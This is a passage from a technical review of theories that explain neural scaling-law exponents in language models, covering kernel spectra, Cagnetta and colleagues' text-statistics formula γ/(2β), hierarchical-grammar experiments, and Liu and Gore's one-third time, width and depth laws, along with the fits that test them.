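The main objection to fixed-kernel theory is that language models are not fixed kernels, because their representations change throughout training. Random features also cannot build up abstractions in layers, which matters on hierarchical data. In earlier experiments on real data, which Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan set out to explain, feature-learning networks also had larger compute exponents than the theory predicted.

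One response is to apply the theory to the features a network has after training. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, showed that a solvable model with fixed features reproduces learning curves on a range of realistic datasets, including when the features come from a trained multilayer network. This keeps the theory applicable but makes it much less useful for forecasting, because one has to train the network before calculating the spectrum.

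Another reply is that language models also work their way down a spectrum, even though the spectrum keeps changing. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, tested this on small language models with the Llama 2 architecture, trained on simple stories. Calculating the full tangent kernel of such models is usually too expensive. Instead, the researchers split the rate at which a small training step reduces the loss into three factors:

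- the sensitivity of the loss to the model's outputs
- the sensitivity of the outputs to the parameters
- the spectral position, which is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the remaining error lies in each mode and scaled to lie between 0 and 1

They could calculate every quantity except the spectral position directly from gradients, so they obtained the spectral position by division. A value near 1 means the model is learning from the dominant modes, and a value near 0 means it is learning from the tail.

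The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. In small models it levelled off, while in larger models it fell further and the loss was lower. The same pattern appeared when the models predicted image pixels. In a separate test, the researchers retrained only the last layer. Models with trained features reached further into the tail of the spectrum than models with random ones. During full training, the outputs also became about ten times more sensitive to the parameters, which partly offset the slowdown from learning weaker modes. With frozen random features, this sensitivity stayed constant.

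These measurements show that the kernel picture describes something real in language models, at least small ones trained on simple text, but not that the spectrum determines the exponent. Nikolaou and colleagues did not predict any exponent from a spectrum, and they used a well-tuned recipe for each model size instead of varying the recipe. They suggest that new architectures or optimizers could help models reach further into the tail. If these helped larger models more than smaller ones, the exponent would rise.

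### Power laws without capabilities

Some researchers accept that spectra explain scaling laws and conclude that they reveal little about intelligence. A covariance matrix records only how pairs of quantities vary together. In the random-feature model, a power law in this matrix's spectrum is enough to produce a power law in the loss, although the features never adapt to the task. Data with the same spectrum as language but no grammar or meaning should therefore give a similar loss curve. A model trained on such data would steadily improve at prediction without gaining any ability that people would recognize as intelligent.

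Simulations by Paquette and colleagues support part of this argument. They compared CIFAR-10 photographs with random Gaussian data that had the same covariance but contained no objects. After a random ReLU layer, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent. For a learner limited to such features, the modes would be almost equally strong in both datasets.

The argument explains the exponent's value less well. The exponent depends on how the target is spread over the modes, which the input covariance does not determine, and it can rise when a network learns features. Nobody has shown that a transformer trained on artificial data with the spectrum of text would have the same exponent as one trained on text. Whatever sets the exponent, a smooth loss curve is not evidence of useful representations, because a learner with random features can also follow a power law. Specific abilities can also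 appear over a narrow range of model sizes while the loss falls steadily, so predicting what a model will be able to do requires a separate argument, even if the loss forecast is accurate.

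## Predicting exponents from the statistics of text

The dimension of the data, the frequencies of quanta and the spectrum of a changing kernel are hard to measure for text, so theories based on them have mostly explained language models' exponents after the fact. Cagnetta and colleagues were the first to predict a language model's data exponent from measured properties of the text. In their theory, a model trained on more text can use information from further back to predict the next token. The exponent depends on how much data it takes to extend this usable context and how much each extension improves prediction.

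### Two statistics of a corpus

The first statistic describes how much context helps. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve from that context. As n grows, H_n falls towards a floor, H_∞. The theory assumes that it does so as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second statistic describes how quickly associations between tokens fade with distance. The word "peanut" makes "butter" much more likely to come next, but has little effect on a word fifty places later. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues calculate how much more or less often the second appears n places after the first than it would by chance. These numbers form a matrix. Its largest singular value measures the strength of the strongest pattern of association at that distance, and falls roughly as n^(−β).

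In this section, γ and β refer to these two properties of text, not to the compute and data exponents written with the same letters in the Chinchilla formula.

### From correlations to an exponent

A model can learn an association only if it stands out from chance in the training data. With D tokens of training data, and leaving out constants, the derivation is:

1. A frequency estimated from D tokens has a random error of about D^(−1/2).
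2. Associations at distance n stand out only if n^(−β) exceeds D^(−1/2), which requires D to exceed n^(2β).
3. The longest usable context, n*, is therefore about D^(1/(2β)).
4. A model that makes full use of this context has a loss of about H_n*. This exceeds the floor by (n*)^(−γ), which equals D^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted data exponent is γ/(2β). It is higher for text with long-range correlations (small β) and entropy that falls quickly as context grows (large γ).

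Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which lowers the loss above the floor by about 35 percent. For WikiText-103, the predicted exponent is 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141. Ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.4 times as long and lowers the loss above the floor by about 28 percent.

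### Measuring the two statistics

To measure β, Cagnetta and colleagues counted pairs of tokens in the training text. In TinyStories, the correlations followed a power law over distances from 1 to 200 tokens, and most stories are no longer than that. In WikiText, they followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. The researchers fitted only the first, because the usable context in their experiments did not extend past that range. They also ignored a bump in the correlations at a distance of about ten tokens.

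The researchers could not estimate γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they trained language models and measured the n-gram loss, the loss on predictions made from exactly n previous tokens. This loss cannot be lower than H_n. For short contexts, it levelled off as the training data grew, which suggests that it had nearly reached H_n. They fitted γ to these short contexts, using lengths from 1 to 16 for TinyStories but only the first three points for WikiText. The formula has no adjustable constants, but the choice of fitting range affects its predictions.

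The value of γ for TinyStories was about the same for LLaMA-style transformers and for GPT-2-style transformers with two different ways of encoding token positions. Mamba, a recurrent design, and an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of matching passages, gave similar entropy curves. A forecaster could therefore measure γ with a familiar recipe and apply it to an unfamiliar one. The intrinsic dimension of text, by contrast, varied with the network used to measure it.

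### How well the predictions matched

The researchers then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of text. Most were GPT-2-style models with about 98 million parameters, but some trained on WikiText had up to 600 million. The researchers checked whether larger models did better, to keep data as the only limit. They also tuned the training settings for each amount of data. The models made several passes over the text, so D is the number of unique tokens, not training steps.

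| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets in the fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 datasets) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 datasets) |

The theory correctly predicts that TinyStories has the higher exponent. Since the networks and training methods were similar, the difference must come mainly from the text. But two datasets are a small sample, and language models wrote one of them.

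The prediction for WikiText is too imprecise for long-range forecasting. At the upper end of its range, 0.166, halving the loss would take about 65 times as much data, but at the lower end, 0.116, it would take about 390 times as much. For TinyStories, the measured exponent fell as the fit included larger datasets, until its interval barely overlapped the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context that the models can process.

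The derivation concerns the reducible loss, but the fits for γ and the measured exponents did not subtract a floor. The comparison is still fair, because in the theory the loss equals the entropy at the longest usable context, and a floor flattens both curves in the same way. However, 0.185 and 0.141 are therefore slopes of the total loss, which makes them more comparable to Kaplan's 0.095 than to the Chinchilla data exponents of around a third.

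### Collapsing the learning curves

The theory also predicts the learning curve for each context length separately. A model should start to benefit from the token n places back when D reaches about n^(2β). For TinyStories, using a context of 32 tokens should therefore take about 39 times as much data as using a context of 4. Dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the n-gram loss by n^γ should make the curves for all n coincide.

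In the GPT-2-style models, the curves lined up on both datasets. The alignment became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues set β outside its error range, or γ for TinyStories outside 0.31 to 0.34. This alignment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the match in exponents, because many theories could produce a single number near 0.185 but few would predict how dozens of curves line up.

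The LLaMA-style models, trained only on TinyStories, were an exception. Their curves lined up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. With a β of 0.65, a context of 32 tokens would take only 15 times as much data as a context of 4, and the formula would predict a data exponent of 0.25. Yet the overall loss of these models was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues leave the discrepancy unexplained. Perhaps the architecture affects how quickly the usable context grows, in which case β measured from the text would not be enough to predict the exponent.

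### The condition on the learner

Step 4 of the derivation assumes that the model uses its available context well. In practice, a model that has just become able to use the token 20 places back will at first use it badly. If the excess loss from this poor use falls as D^(−δ), summing it over all distances up to n* gives an overall data exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β).

The text therefore determines the exponent only if δ is larger than γ/(2β), meaning that predictions within the usable context improve faster than the growth of the context lowers the loss. Otherwise the learner determines it, so a learner with a δ of 0.1 would have a data exponent of 0.1 on TinyStories, even though the text's statistics would allow 0.185.

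Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories. For each context length, up to 12 tokens, they used only datasets at least ten times larger than the estimated threshold. Every estimate was above 0.185. The exact values are uncertain because they depend on the floor subtracted from each curve, which they chose to make the remaining loss as close to a power law as possible.

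### A hierarchy that shallow networks cannot learn

Artificial data show why some learners fail this condition. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a simplified grammar that generates sequences of symbols. A class label expands into a short group of symbols, each of which expands into another group, and so on for a fixed number of levels. Each symbol has m alternative expansions, which act as synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion. The researchers draw the rules at random, and the learner has to recover the class label from the final sequence.

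Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol and 2 symbols in each group. With three levels, there are about 17 million possible sequences, each 8 symbols long. With four levels, there are about 280 trillion, each 16 symbols long. In experiments with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer had to see a substantial fraction of all possible sequences. Deep networks needed as many examples as the number of classes multiplied by the number of synonyms per symbol once for each level, which is about 4,100 for three levels and 33,000 for four.

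Deep networks need less data because they find synonyms. Synonymous groups of symbols have the same correlation with the class label, so the network can treat them as one higher-level symbol, which shortens the problem. It then repeats the process at the next level. When the researchers removed these correlations from the data, deep networks failed too.

Deep networks also needed exponentially more data in the lazy regime, where they behave like kernel methods, even if their architecture matched the hierarchy. Kernel methods and shallow networks cannot build the higher-level symbols, so on text they would probably learn to use longer contexts too slowly to meet the condition on δ. The manifold theory does not cover the random hierarchy model. With some settings the model generates every possible sequence, so the data do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and changing a single symbol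 can change the answer.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, adapted the model from classification to predicting the last token of a sequence, and first derived the relation between the amount of data and the usable context. A learner that counts contexts needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with context length, but one that reconstructs the hidden symbols needs an amount that grows only as a power of context length. The loss of their transformers fell in steps, one for each level of the hierarchy, which together approximated a power law. They did not prove that networks trained by gradient descent must learn this way.

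Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea on Shakespeare's plays, using transformers that predicted single characters. Correlations between characters faded with a β of about 1.4, so doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much data. The amount of data at which models with short contexts stopped improving followed this rule, and Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. They note that β depends on both the corpus and the tokenization. Whoever trains the model chooses the tokenization, so β is not purely a property of the text. Kaplan and colleagues expected the exponents to stay the same under a different tokenization, which would hold here only if γ changed in proportion to β.

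### An architecture with twice the exponent

A learner can also achieve a better exponent than γ/(2β). In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and convolutional networks to predict the last token in data from the random hierarchy model. The convolutional networks had one layer for each level of the hierarchy, and each filter covered one group of symbols.

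One experiment used a vocabulary of 16 symbols, with 4 synonyms for each symbol and 2 symbols in each group. Under these rules, γ and β are both about 2, so the formula predicts a data exponent of 0.5. The transformers' loss fell with this exponent, while the convolutional networks' loss fell with an exponent of about 1.

The difference comes from translation symmetry. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which suits a grammar whose rules are also the same everywhere. Once the network has learned to recognize synonyms close to the last token, where the correlations are strongest, it can recognize them at any position. It can then detect correlations between the last token and distant higher-level symbols, which are stronger than those with the raw tokens beneath them. Each further level of the hierarchy therefore takes m times as much data, compared with m^2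 times for a transformer.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained networks with the same local connections as the convolutional ones but separate filters at each position. These networks kept up with the convolutional networks for the first two steps in the loss, then slowed to the transformers' rate. In the second, they trained transformers with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent to rule out the optimizer as the cause. Adam was faster by a constant factor, but the exponent was the same.

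On this artificial data, changing the optimizer affected only the coefficient, while changing the architecture doubled the exponent, although the data's statistics stayed the same. The formula γ/(2β) therefore describes learners that can detect distant structure only through correlations between raw tokens and, unlike the minimax rates in statistics, does not limit every learner. Natural language is much less regular than the artificial grammar, and nobody has shown that a convolutional network, or any other architecture, has a similar advantage on text.

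### A universality class for each dataset

Cagnetta and colleagues conjecture that many deep architectures form a universality class, meaning that they share the same data exponent when trained on the same text, though the exponent varies between datasets. They would share it because the length of the usable context limits the loss for all of them. The class might include state-space models such as Mamba, and even convolutional networks. Kernel methods and shallow networks would fall outside it, with lower exponents.

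If the conjecture is right, an exponent measured with one architecture in the class holds for all the others. The evidence for this on text comes only from transformers trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it includes no comparison of optimizers. The tests with Mamba and the n-gram model checked only the entropy curve, which any sufficiently good predictor should reproduce, and did not measure how quickly those models improve with more data.

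Cagnetta and colleagues write that the theory seems to reveal a fundamental limit on language models, set by the statistics of the data. But they also accept that a better class may exist, citing the result for convolutional networks on artificial grammars as a reason to think that some undiscovered combination of architecture and learning algorithm could achieve larger exponents. A forecast based on γ/(2β) could therefore be too pessimistic about a new recipe, and the theory provides no way to tell in advance whether a recipe belongs to the class.

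### Longer contexts and other kinds of text

Even with the largest datasets in these experiments, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. With WikiText's β, ten thousand times as much data would lengthen the usable context about 130 times, to a few thousand tokens. This is far beyond the roughly 32 tokens at which the correlations in WikiText start to follow a different power law. The data exponent should also change past that distance, unless γ changes to compensate.

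Later work provides some evidence about γ over longer distances. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four pretrained models to measure how much prediction improves when the context doubles in length. The improvement shrank as a power of context length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38 for books and scientific documents. If H_n follows the law that Cagnetta and colleagues assume, this exponent is γ. The measurement does not require knowing the floor, which cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another. With a β of 0.9, these values would give data exponents between 0.15 and 0.21. However, Lufkin and colleagues did not measure learning curves, and a second method gave values about 0.06 higher.

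They found no single power law for computer code or for formal mathematical proofs. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand characters and then began to fall. The idea of a growing usable context could still apply to such data, but there would be no single γ to put into the formula, and the loss might not follow a power law.

Natural text also has exceptions. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theoretical curve for entropy against context length with measurements from several models and datasets. The curve fits most of them very well, but for Qwen and Llama models the entropy at first falls faster than a power law, and for Wikipedia the curve bends more sharply than the theory predicts. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ at short contexts, so their value may depend on the range they chose.

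In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a word when the earlier words are in their original order instead of scrambled. Across ten corpora from six language families, this benefit fell approximately in inverse proportion to distance. The average exponent, 1.04, is close to the measured values of β but does not confirm them, because it describes the effect of word order and not the correlation between pairs of tokens.

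As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the full test of the exponent formula. In the main published response, Liu and Gore argue that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match only the early part of language-model training, and that the loss later falls with an exponent of about one third regardless of the data. They suggest that the two theories may describe different stages of training. The difference between the exponents is probably smaller than it looks, because the exponent of one third describes the loss above a fitted floor, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured the total loss.

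## Exponents that arise without power laws in the data

The quantization model, the kernel theories and the theory based on text statistics all start from a power law in the data, in the frequencies of skills, the strengths of modes or the correlations between tokens. Experiments on random walks suggest that a network's loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none, which would mean that at least some scaling exponents have another source. Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents of current language models come from features that nearly all these models share, while the data mainly affect the coefficients.

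### Random walks on graphs

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov generated sequences from a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. They started at a node and repeatedly moved to a random neighbour. Each node was a token, and a transformer learned to predict the next one. The next node depends only on the current one, so the task amounts to learning a table of transition probabilities.

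The simplest graphs were Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to share an edge. Most nodes then have a similar number of neighbours, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially, so the data contain no power law. One such graph had 8,192 nodes with about 13 neighbours each. The researchers trained two-layer transformers of various widths on walks through it, tried 14 learning rates, and kept the best of three runs for each setting.

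The loss fell toward a floor as a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The mean squared error of an exponential fit was about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

The researchers repeated the experiment on other graphs and on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text matched English only in how often one token follows another. More complex text came from small transformers trained on real web pages.

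| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Graph with a power law in the number of neighbours, 8,000 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Text with only the token-pair frequencies of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
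| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Adding a power law to the 8,000-node graph hardly changed the data exponent, but other properties of the data had large effects. The data exponent doubled between the smallest and largest random graphs, and the parameter exponent halved between token-pair text and natural text. The experiments show that the loss can follow a power law when the data does not, but they do not show that the exponent is independent of the data.

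They also show that the learner affects the exponent. A program that counted transitions would approach the lowest possible loss as 1/D, an exponent of 1. On the two smaller random graphs, the transformers improved more slowly than that, although the data allowed the faster rate.

The training recipe also affected the exponents for natural text. The values in the table come from networks with maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. With the standard rule, the parameter exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50, and the data exponent was 0.51 instead of 0.41. The context length and batch size also differed, so the rule may not be the only cause.

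Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents are sensitive to the range of sizes in the fit, and that the graph results depended on careful tuning. They also point out that small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though the network could represent one. An ideal training method for each size might therefore remove the power law in model size. Power laws might also develop in the network's internal activity during training, in which case a version of the kernel explanation could still hold.

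### Why loss might fall with the cube root of training time

Liu and Gore's position paper combines three mechanisms from earlier work, one each for training time, width and depth. The first concerns the softmax, which turns a language model's raw scores for each token, called logits, into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must make that token's logit much larger than the others.

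Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer network that learns to match the output probabilities of a fixed teacher network. They measured training time, t, as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When the target probabilities are peaked, meaning concentrated on a few options, the argument runs as follows:

1. The weights soon point in roughly the right direction. After that, the main change is growth in the scale of the logits, s.
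2. The model remains unsure about inputs on which its two highest logits are close together. As s grows, the gaps widen, so the share of such inputs falls as 1/s, and so does the reducible loss.
3. The gradient that makes s grow is the slope of this loss, which falls as 1/s^2.
4. If s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s^2, then s^3 is proportional to t, so s grows as t^(1/3).
5. The reducible loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

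Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation needs only peaked targets, not a power law in the data, and it holds while s is large but still far below the teacher's scale. When the targets were nearly flat, the loss fell almost exponentially instead. The exponent of one third also appeared with power-law inputs, with added layers, and in a network trained to classify handwritten digits. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) provides a separate derivation.

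To see whether language is peaked enough, Liu and colleagues took Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Random logits with that entropy would need a standard deviation of 6.87, above the roughly 4.55 at which the peaked regime begins. They then measured the loss of Pythia models at successive stages of training. After they subtracted a fitted constant from each model's loss, the later parts of the curves overlapped and fell with exponents close to one third.

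The logits matched the theory less well. Their scale grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The researchers saw the same pattern in their one-layer network when they added weight decay, and they attribute it to weights that keep rotating after they stop growing. The derivation does not cover that case. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers another explanation. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects relevant earlier tokens, also uses softmax, and in Pythia the attention logits kept growing as t^(1/3) late in training. Any softmax that must learn a peaked distribution could then slow the whole network.

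The time law becomes a data law only if training time is proportional to the number of tokens. This holds for a single pass through the data at constant batch size and learning rate, and Liu and Gore argue that good tuning makes it approximately true more generally. On this view, the number of training steps limits progress more than the supply of unique text, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes through it could keep lowering the loss. The time law can fail under Adam, although *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that the best loss still scales with data with an exponent of one third.

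### Why loss might fall in inverse proportion to width

A network's width, m, is the length of the vectors that represent tokens inside it. A language model has to represent far more tokens and concepts than it has dimensions, and it can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied superposition in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list.

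Suppose the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−(1+a)). Without superposition, the network represents each of the m most common features in its own direction and leaves out the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the omitted features, which falls as m^(−a). This is the quantization model's result, with features in place of quanta. In both cases, the data determine the exponent.

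With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between those directions. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so the squared error falls as 1/m unless the feature frequencies fall so steeply that a exceeds 0.5. In that case the exponent was about 2a.

Changing the weight decay switched the network between these two regimes. For a = 0.2, strong weight decay should give an exponent of 0.2, while replacing the decay with a push towards unit-length vectors should give an exponent of 1. In this network, one optimizer setting therefore determines whether the exponent depends on the data.

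Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four open families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. However, larger models in these families are usually both wider and deeper, so the fit does not show that width caused the whole decline.

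### Why loss might fall in inverse proportion to depth

Each layer in a transformer adds a correction to the vector it receives, through what is called a residual connection. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways a network might use its layers. If each layer built a higher level of abstraction on the one before, the benefit of extra depth would depend on the structure of the data. If the layers approximated a smooth, continuous transformation, the loss after full training should fall as 1/ℓ^3, where ℓ is the number of layers.

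The third possibility is that many layers do similar work and their errors average out. Each of the ℓ layers then supplies about 1/ℓ of the total change. If their errors are independent, the squared error of the sum is proportional to 1/ℓ, and so is the loss.

The internal activity of language models is more consistent with averaging. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the vectors by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change, and the changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, unlike steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and obtained a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which rules out an exponent of 3 but leaves a wide range around 1. They acknowledge that they did not derive the separation of width and depth from first principles,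 and that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

### From three laws to one third and one sixth

Liu and Gore add the three terms to an irreducible loss, L0:

L = c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0

The exponents for model size and compute follow from this formula.

1. A transformer has about N = 12m^2ℓ parameters, since each layer contains matrices whose size grows as m^2.
2. Minimizing c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ for a given N gives m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). The best ratio of width to depth is therefore constant, and both grow as N^(1/3).
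3. The width and depth terms are inversely proportional to m and ℓ, so together they fall as N^(−1/3).
4. If training time is proportional to data, the data term falls as D^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the formula γ = αβ/(α+β) gives a compute exponent of 1/6.

At the best allocation, N and D each grow as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. The one-third exponent for model size depends on designers keeping the network's proportions roughly constant. If they added only layers, the width term would stop falling. With the coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss.

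### How well the laws fit

Liu and Gore mainly fixed the exponents at their predicted values and fitted only the coefficients. As a check, they also let some exponents vary.

| Models | Time or data exponent | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
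| Farseer, 324 runs | 0.35 ± 0.01 | not separable | not separable | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time law has the best support, but the range of 0.31 to 0.37 for its exponent still leaves a forecaster with considerable uncertainty. Halving the part of the loss due to limited training would take 9.4 times as long with an exponent of 0.31 and 6.5 times as long with 0.37.

The evidence for the width and depth laws is much weaker. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to only six models, and they call the result less conclusive than the one for time. In Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. Chinchilla is therefore the only one of the three families that tests both exponents. Depth is especially hard to measure because, at the best allocation, its term makes up only a sixth of the reducible loss, compared with a third for width and half for time.

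The choice of runs may also have favoured the predictions. Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, about a fifth of the Farseer total, because they considered these runs too short to follow the asymptotic law. They chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents, then tested those exponents on the remaining runs.

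Other fits to the Chinchilla runs give different data exponents. The depth paper found 0.30 and Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.37, each with a stated error of 0.02 or less. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, most of the exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. One third is a reasonable summary of these results, but they do not establish it as a constant.

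All three families are also transformers that use softmax, so the fits can show that the numbers agree with the theory for this kind of model, but not which changes to the recipe would leave the exponents unchanged.

If the exponents are fixed, the coefficients account for all the differences between recipes, and those differences can still be large. Pythia's data coefficient is about twice Chinchilla's, so with an exponent of one third, Pythia would need about eight times as much data to make the data term equally small. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch size is partly responsible.

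### The conflict with text statistics

A data exponent of one third for all text conflicts with the values of 0.14 and 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for their two datasets. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training, which follows from the softmax mechanism. Early in training, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent can depend on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the one-third law applies.

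This is plausible for a single training run, but it does not closely match Cagnetta's experiments. Those models were trained for several passes over each dataset with tuned settings, so their losses were not snapshots from early in training. The experiments also varied the number of unique tokens, whereas the one-third law concerns training length. Both explanations could be correct, because a model trained for a long time on a small dataset would still lack information about rare or distant associations.

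A simpler explanation is that the two datasets have different loss floors. Cagnetta's exponents are slopes of the total loss, so different floors could produce different slopes even if the reducible loss fell with the same exponent. If that exponent were one third, slopes of 0.185 and 0.141 would imply that about 56 and 42 percent of the total loss was reducible. A floor would also explain why the slope for the stories fell as the datasets grew, although the slope for Wikipedia did not fall. However, the one-third law does not explain why the learning curves for different context lengths lined up, which was the strongest evidence for Cagnetta's mechanism.

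A direct test would train the same models on two kinds of text with very different statistics, for long enough to estimate the irreducible loss on each accurately. Cagnetta's theory predicts that the reducible loss late in training will have different exponents on the two kinds of text, while Liu and Gore's predicts the same exponent on both.

### Recipes that could leave the class

Liu and Gore hypothesize that current language models belong to a single universality class, an idea they call neural scaling universality. They expect the class to include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. They say the hypothesis needs more verification.

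If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster can reuse the exponents for new data and many new recipes. But the exponents depend on softmax, superposition and layers that average their errors, so a recipe that changed any of these could change the exponents. For example, a model could avoid a single softmax over the whole vocabulary by choosing a group of tokens first and then a token within the group. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* suggests that this, or an optimizer that rotates weights more effectively, might change the time exponent. If attention is the real bottleneck, changing only the output layer would not be enough to change that exponent.

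Experiments on small networks show how attention can affect the depth law. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had networks predict the answer for a new input from a list of examples. Some networks used softmax attention, and others used a simplified linear version. The easier task was to copy the answer of the best-matching example. Softmax networks solved it with one layer, while the linear networks' depth exponent varied with the spectrum of the data. The harder task was to average the answers of the two best matches. Linear networks stopped improving after one or two layers, but the loss of softmax networks fell with depth ℓ approximately as 1/ℓ for every spectrum tested.

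Softmax attention can focus on the relevant examples, so it learns strong and weak patterns in parallel instead of learning the strongest first. In these experiments, the choice of attention determined whether the data controlled the depth exponent. Peng and colleagues caution that their networks leave out much of a real language model and that the mechanism may not dominate in one.

Other classes could scale considerably better. If a new architecture used its layers to approximate a smooth transformation, with a depth exponent of 3, the best model-size exponent would rise from 1/3 to 3/7 and the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16. Starting from the same loss and compute, the new architecture would need about 4.6 times less compute to match the old recipe after the latter had scaled up a millionfold. A higher time exponent would matter more. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*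 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an exponent of about 1 in a teacher-student model with superposition, regardless of the data statistics, and Liu and Gore cite this as preliminary evidence that other classes exist. If a language model achieved that exponent for data and kept 1/3 for model size, its compute exponent would be 1/4, and it would need 100 times less compute at the same point.

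## What happens to exponents when the architecture changes

Most of the theories so far predict that an ordinary change of architecture, with the data held fixed, changes the coefficients of the scaling law but not its exponents. Researchers can test this by training several architectures on the same data at several sizes and comparing the exponents. In such experiments, some changes had almost no effect on the exponent for compute, one raised it by more than a third, and another nearly tripled it.

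### Early evidence for a constant gap

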